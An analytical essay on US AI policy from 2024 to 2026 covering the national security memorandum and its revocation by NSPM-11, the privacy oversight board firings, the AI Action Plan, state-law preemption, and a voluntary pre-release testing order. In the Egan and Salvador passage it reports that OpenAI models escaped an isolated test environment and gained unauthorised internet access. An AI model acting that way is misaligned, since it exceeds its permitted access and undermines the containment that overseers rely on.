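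Hendrix focused less on individual provisions than on the memorandum's main purpose, which he saw as bringing AI into every part of the security apparatus. He counted seven uses of the same phrase about human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety, and thought such language could obscure that purpose. He also thought the government depended on a handful of companies for the technology.

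### What happened to the rules

Patel warned that the documents might not survive a new administration, and Pugh noted that Republicans had already called for repeals. The Memorandum formally remained in force for more than sixteen months after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Trump rescinded the Memorandum and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That phrase almost certainly covers the Framework, which existed to carry out section 4.2 of Biden's Memorandum. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House accused the old policy of imposing "ideological mandates" and making the government dependent on single vendors.

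NSPM-11 rules out censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it has no list of prohibited uses. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It gives officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems that is consistent, as far as appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. Biden had required the Framework to be public where feasible, but Trump did not require this of its replacement. The only waivers in NSPM-11 itself let agencies keep working with companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end.

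The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw greater caution in NSPM-11 and an executive order issued the same week. The text partly supports both readings. Trump ordered new testing methods and required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but removed the specific protections for people whom agencies might watch or label as threats.

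NSPM-11 also weakened one of the checks that Deeks hoped for. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. A company can still decide what to build but has much less power to object once an agency uses its product. Deeks's preferred remedy, a statute, would have been harder for a new president to remove than a memorandum.

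### What happened to the Oversight Board

The Board lost most of its members long before Trump rescinded the Memorandum. Lawfare reported that he fired all its Democratic members on 27 January 2025, leaving it without the quorum it needed to open investigations and issue reports as a board. Travis LeBlanc, one of those fired, warned in an interview that Just Security published that weak oversight could expose Americans to excessive surveillance.

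LeBlanc and another fired member, Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025), but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended the ruling that July. It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court sided with Trump, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concluded that similar protections against removal at other agencies now appeared "to be on precarious legal footing".

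The Board continued to publish reports, including one in November 2025 on the FBI's AI tools, among them facial recognition from Clearview AI. Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, reported that it disclosed, for the first time, the bureau's use of commercially available data. Patel and Toomey had wanted this kind of information made public. In April 2026 the staff published a favourable report on a major surveillance programme, Section 702, while Congress was considering whether to renew it. Senator Ron Wyden attacked the report as the work of the one remaining member, Beth Williams, a former official in Trump's first administration. A spokesperson replied that the staff were working under rules the full Board had adopted in October 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising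 independence questions* (2026). The Board's *Events and Press* page also describes a more critical staff report, which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity.

These reports show that a small staff can still reveal useful facts. They don't settle whether the Board can challenge a president who can dismiss its members, and Patel and Toomey had valued the Board most for its independence. Their plan for a stronger body included six-year terms, full-time members and more money, but no protection against dismissal. After *Slaughter*, it is doubtful that Congress could provide such protection.

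LeBlanc and Felten's case was still undecided in November 2026, when Hannah James of the Brennan Center published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). Even if they win, the Board will have the narrow remit and part-time members that led Patel and Toomey to ask for something stronger.

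## The revocation of the Biden order and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of his inauguration on 20 January 2025, much faster than he dealt with the Memorandum. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order put the White House advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security in charge of writing the Action Plan, according to the official summary in CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

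Trump also ordered a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order, and gave OMB 60 days to revise its guidance for agencies. In *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that the revocation alone changed little because agencies had finished nearly all the tasks Biden set them. They expected the revised guidance to matter more. Their argument works for one-off tasks such as risk assessments, but less well for AI developers' duty to report on their largest models, because that duty had no end date.

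### What Just Security published that week

Just Security's weekly digest for 18 to 24 January, its collection on Trump's executive actions and its AI archive contain no article devoted to the revocation. The digest lists Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds's article on the DHS inventory and eight short explainers on the new administration, covering subjects such as the border, the January 6 pardons and the Paris climate agreement. One explainer, *What Just Happened* by Justin Hendrix, covered Stargate, for which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle promised $100 billion at first and $500 billion within five years. Hendrix gave the revocation one paragraph, tracing it to the 2024 Republican platform, in which the party accused Biden's order of imposing "radical leftwing ideas" on AI. He added that Biden, too, had promoted large data centres.

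Sam Winter-Levy's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework* mentioned the revocation in half a sentence and focused on the AI diffusion rule, which Biden's officials had issued on 13 January to control exports of advanced chips. The rule gave eighteen close partners almost unrestricted access and continued to block exports to adversaries such as China. Most other countries faced a cap, which they could raise by tightening security and cutting ties with Chinese technology. Nvidia and Oracle objected that the caps would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Winter-Levy replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips even for itself.

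Winter-Levy expected Trump to adjust the rule but thought he might come to like it, since he could use access to chips as a bargaining tool. By 8 May the administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect a week later, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). That same month, Trump announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Winter-Levy was right that bargaining with chips would appeal to Trump, but Trump didn't need Biden's tiers to do it.

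### Rosen's forecast

In *The AI Presidency*, Rosen had predicted before the inauguration that change might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Agencies had spent years building their own procedures for AI, and Trump's first-term orders of 2019 and 2020 had already called for safe and transparent systems. She expected fewer reporting requirements, more self-regulation by companies, rules aimed at particular uses of AI instead of its development, and tougher export controls against China.

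Rosen was right about reporting requirements, but the institutions outlasted the order. The Memorandum stayed in force until June 2026. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although British officials had wondered whether Trump would scrap it.

Her forecast on China was less accurate. In July 2025 the Commerce Department reversed an earlier restriction and let Nvidia sell China the H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. She had also called the Paris AI summit in February a test of whether Trump would cooperate with China on governance. Vice President JD Vance attacked "onerous regulation" in his speech there.

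### What the Action Plan's future critics and drafters wanted

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, had already argued for competing with China through openness. Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military were using one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the report in support of a bill that could have stopped American companies from releasing open-weight models.

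McBride and Ball responded in November 2024 with *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. Few countries can afford to train an advanced model, so most will build on whatever open model they can get. China was already releasing good ones. If American companies stopped releasing open models, they argued, China would gain much of the world market. They also doubted that secrecy protects a model, because rivals can train their own systems on its answers.

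The article conceded that users can strip the safety features from an open model and that its developer cannot monitor how they use it. It treated the Llama case as less worrying because the model dated from early 2023 and China already had better ones. That reasoning is good for an old model, but it would not cover a future American release with capabilities Chinese models lacked, and no company can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

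Ball joined the White House science office in 2025 and helped draft the Action Plan. CSET lists the plan's official authors as Michael Kratsios, the office's director; David Sacks, the AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The Action Plan endorsed open models, as McBride and Ball had urged.

Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, and Cole Salvador also wanted America to stay ahead of China, but thought some oversight would help. In *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), they warned that one disaster could turn the public against AI and bring on heavy regulation. By 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power. Egan and Salvador cited an analysis that associated the accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction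 worldwide.

They asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents and agree with companies in advance on how to respond to a crisis. The 72 per cent figure is an association, and high building costs were also hurting the nuclear industry. But their proposals were modest enough to be worth adopting even if the nuclear comparison is loose. In 2026, Egan and Ruby Scanlon wrote for the Center for a New American Security about a "warning shot": OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised internet access. The incident was much less serious than Chernobyl, but a reporting system should collect early warnings like it.

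Clara Apt and Rosen published a thematic roundup of other proposals, *Shaping the AI Action Plan*, on 18 March 2025. By that day, the White House had received more than 8,700 comments, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Officials had not yet released any, so outsiders could read only those the senders had published themselves. According to FGS Global (2025), Google and OpenAI asked for federal law to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Anthropic wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute and restrict H20 chip sales to China. GovTech's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* reported that many other respondents wanted risk management and human rights to come first.

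### Geltzer's six questions

Joshua Geltzer, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, posed six questions in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan Is Coming*, five days before the White House released *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The answers below come from the plan's text.

| Geltzer's question | Answer in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| How broad is the plan? | Very broad, with three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security |
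| What does it offer on infrastructure and power? | Faster permits, exemptions from some environmental reviews, and federal land for data centres and power plants |
| What does it offer on the human costs? | Studies of AI's effect on jobs, and retraining from existing funds for workers whom AI displaces |
| Where does it land on export controls? | Stricter enforcement and new limits on parts for chipmaking machines, with no position on the H20 |
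| How does the United States fit in globally? | Sell American AI to allies, and oppose burdensome rules and Chinese influence in international bodies |
| Does it take sides in legal disputes? | Pressure on states that regulate AI, but no position on copyright or on whether chatbot output is protected speech |

Geltzer had warned that a broad plan would struggle to reconcile selling American technology widely with keeping the best of it from rivals. The administration adopted both aims. One of the three executive orders Trump signed with the plan gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create an export programme for packages of American AI technology, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The plan also proposed exploring ways to verify where exported chips end up. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy institute that had promoted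 the idea, welcomed the proposal but noted that Congress would have to fund the enforcement staff.

The orders bind federal agencies, whereas the plan is a set of recommendations. One unusual recommendation was for the Federal Trade Commission to reconsider completed cases against companies, including settlements, if they burdened AI innovation. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan* noted that the commission rarely reopens final orders.

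### Winter-Levy's assessment

Two days after the release, Winter-Levy wrote that the plan had more in common with Biden's policies than Trump's language suggested. Both administrations wanted to help American AI companies grow, get agencies to use more AI and speed up permits for data centres and their power supply. Geltzer had pointed out that Trump's officials were still carrying out Biden's scheme to open federal land to data centres.

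Winter-Levy noted that the AI Action Plan avoided the word "safety" and paid more attention to "ideological bias" in models. But the plan assigned CAISI to evaluate whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also backed research into how models work and how to control them, and proposed a centre through which AI labs and the government would share incident reports. That met part of Egan and Salvador's request, and some safety advocates gave the plan qualified support.

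Winter-Levy doubted that CAISI would have the money, experts and legal authority to do its work, and wanted Congress to establish it in statute. The administration was asking for more technical work, but its cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, had often dismissed employees still on probation, who tended to be younger and better with technology.

He also found little in the plan to explain the H20 decision, which the administration had made a week earlier. The plan described denying advanced computing to adversaries as a matter of national security, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to keep those adversaries "addicted to the American technology stack". Winter-Levy thought the trade-off was hard and wanted the plan to say how officials should make it. He had doubts about enforcement too, because the *Financial Times* had just reported that smugglers moved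 at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips into China in three months. He suspected that Trump was avoiding tougher controls to protect trade talks with Beijing.

Lutnick's reasoning resembles McBride and Ball's argument about open models, but the argument is weaker for chips. Anyone can copy a free model without limit, and China already had good models. But China was short of advanced chips, so each H20 it bought added computing power that it would have struggled to get elsewhere. Egan later rejected the "addiction" theory in "Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology".

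Winter-Levy called the plan's failure to address immigration a "critical omission". About half of the AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and immigrants had founded almost two-thirds of the top AI start-ups. Biden had addressed immigration in both his order and the Memorandum. Winter-Levy attributed the omission to a divide over skilled immigration between Trump's supporters in the technology industry and his populist base. He expected job losses from AI to strain the same coalition, and called the plan's support for retraining "perfunctory".

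### Can a president withhold money from states that regulate AI?

Weeks before the Action Plan's release, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to discourage such laws without Congress. It proposed that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) look for state AI rules that interfere with its work.

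David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, objected to the plan's funding conditions in *The AI Action Plan and Federalism*. He argued mainly that the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, so the executive cannot add conditions that Congress never authorised. Even when Congress attaches conditions to money for states, they must be clear, relate to the programme being funded and leave the state a real choice. Rubenstein thought the plan could fail all three tests, because nobody had defined "burdensome" regulation or "AI-related" funding. A state that regulated AI in hiring might lose a transport grant for improving traffic flow.

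He argued that the Communications Act gives the FCC no authority over AI. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. They also expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance.

The administration argued that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy", state or federal, at such an early stage. Companies usually offer an AI product nationwide, and small companies find it hardest to comply with many different state laws. That is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but the administration was not offering one. Rubenstein described its aim as a "regulatory vacuum" in the states.

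Rubenstein overstated the vagueness of the funding proposal. Under the plan, agencies were to act within existing law and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also included a promise not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, as Built In's *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect* noted. An agency that followed those instructions would have trouble justifying the loss of the traffic grant. Rubenstein's point about Congress is stronger, but how strong depends on how much discretion each grant programme already gives the agency. A critique in Tech Policy Press likewise concluded that the plan's legality would depend largely on how agencies carried it out.

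### The order on state AI laws

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states with "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. Naming a specific fund made the threat clearer than it had been in July, but did not provide the congressional authorisation that Rubenstein had found missing.

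The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the order unconstitutional and argued that its main power was the threat of federal action. Rubenstein had similarly predicted that vague conditions would deter states before any official withheld money. Some Republicans were also unhappy, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who had reacted with alarm to reports of the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog supported Rubenstein on the FCC, noting that courts have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting agencies displace state law.

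In the same order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law on preemption, which suggests that the White House also saw the limits of acting alone. The White House followed up on 20 March 2026, according to "How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism" (Ko and Stroud, 2026). Six days later, Just Security published another article by Rubenstein, "Beware the AI Preemption Trap".

### The order on testing before release

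By the spring of 2026 the White House was considering federal checks on the most capable models. The Week's *AI* attributed the change partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose superior hacking abilities alarmed national security officials, and partly to Sacks's departure in March. Trump nearly signed an order in May but withdrew it over fears that a 90-day review would slow American companies, and one source told Lawfare that he "just hates regulation".

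The order he signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency leads the development of a classified test of hacking ability, which will determine which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of the New York University centre where Paul Barrett was deputy director, thought this was half of a good policy. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), she accepted that many AI risks are too hard to measure for the kind of government approval required for new drugs. Hacking is easier to measure, she argued, because whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it are both yes-or-no questions. In her view, the order would therefore produce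 the measurable threshold that a mandatory system needs. But she objected that Trump had left companies free to ignore it, and that a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind.

Matthew Ferren and Vinh Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, were less confident about the threshold and about how much mandatory review would help. Nguyen pointed out that a model may look unremarkable when tested alone but become dangerous once connected to other tools. A single exploit is easy to verify, as Olaizola Rosenblat argued, but a failed attempt does not show that a model is harmless. Ferren expected the leading American labs to take part voluntarily, if only to avoid stricter rules, and warned that other models might soon match the hacking skills of the labs' models. A mandatory American review would not stop a foreign developer from releasing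 such a model.

Ferren also noted that the government had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially, and suggested that the order gave the Treasury a leading role because it was one of the few agencies that still had people to do the work. Winter-Levy had raised the same problem about CAISI a year earlier.

In May, before Trump softened the order, Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) that Trump's approach was worse than the Biden policies that technology investors had fought. The signed version is stricter than Biden's order in that it seeks access to models before release, but looser in that it does not require developers to report their own test results, as Biden's did.

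J. Benton Heath (2026), also writing in Just Security, did not see the June order as a "pivot". He thought Trump was governing AI as he governed much else, through alliances with private companies and control over the movement of goods, money and information. Four days after his article appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street's *Model Panic*. The government could evidently restrain a developer without the mandatory review that Olaizola Rosenblat wanted, but it also acted without the tested threshold that was supposed to justify such restraint.
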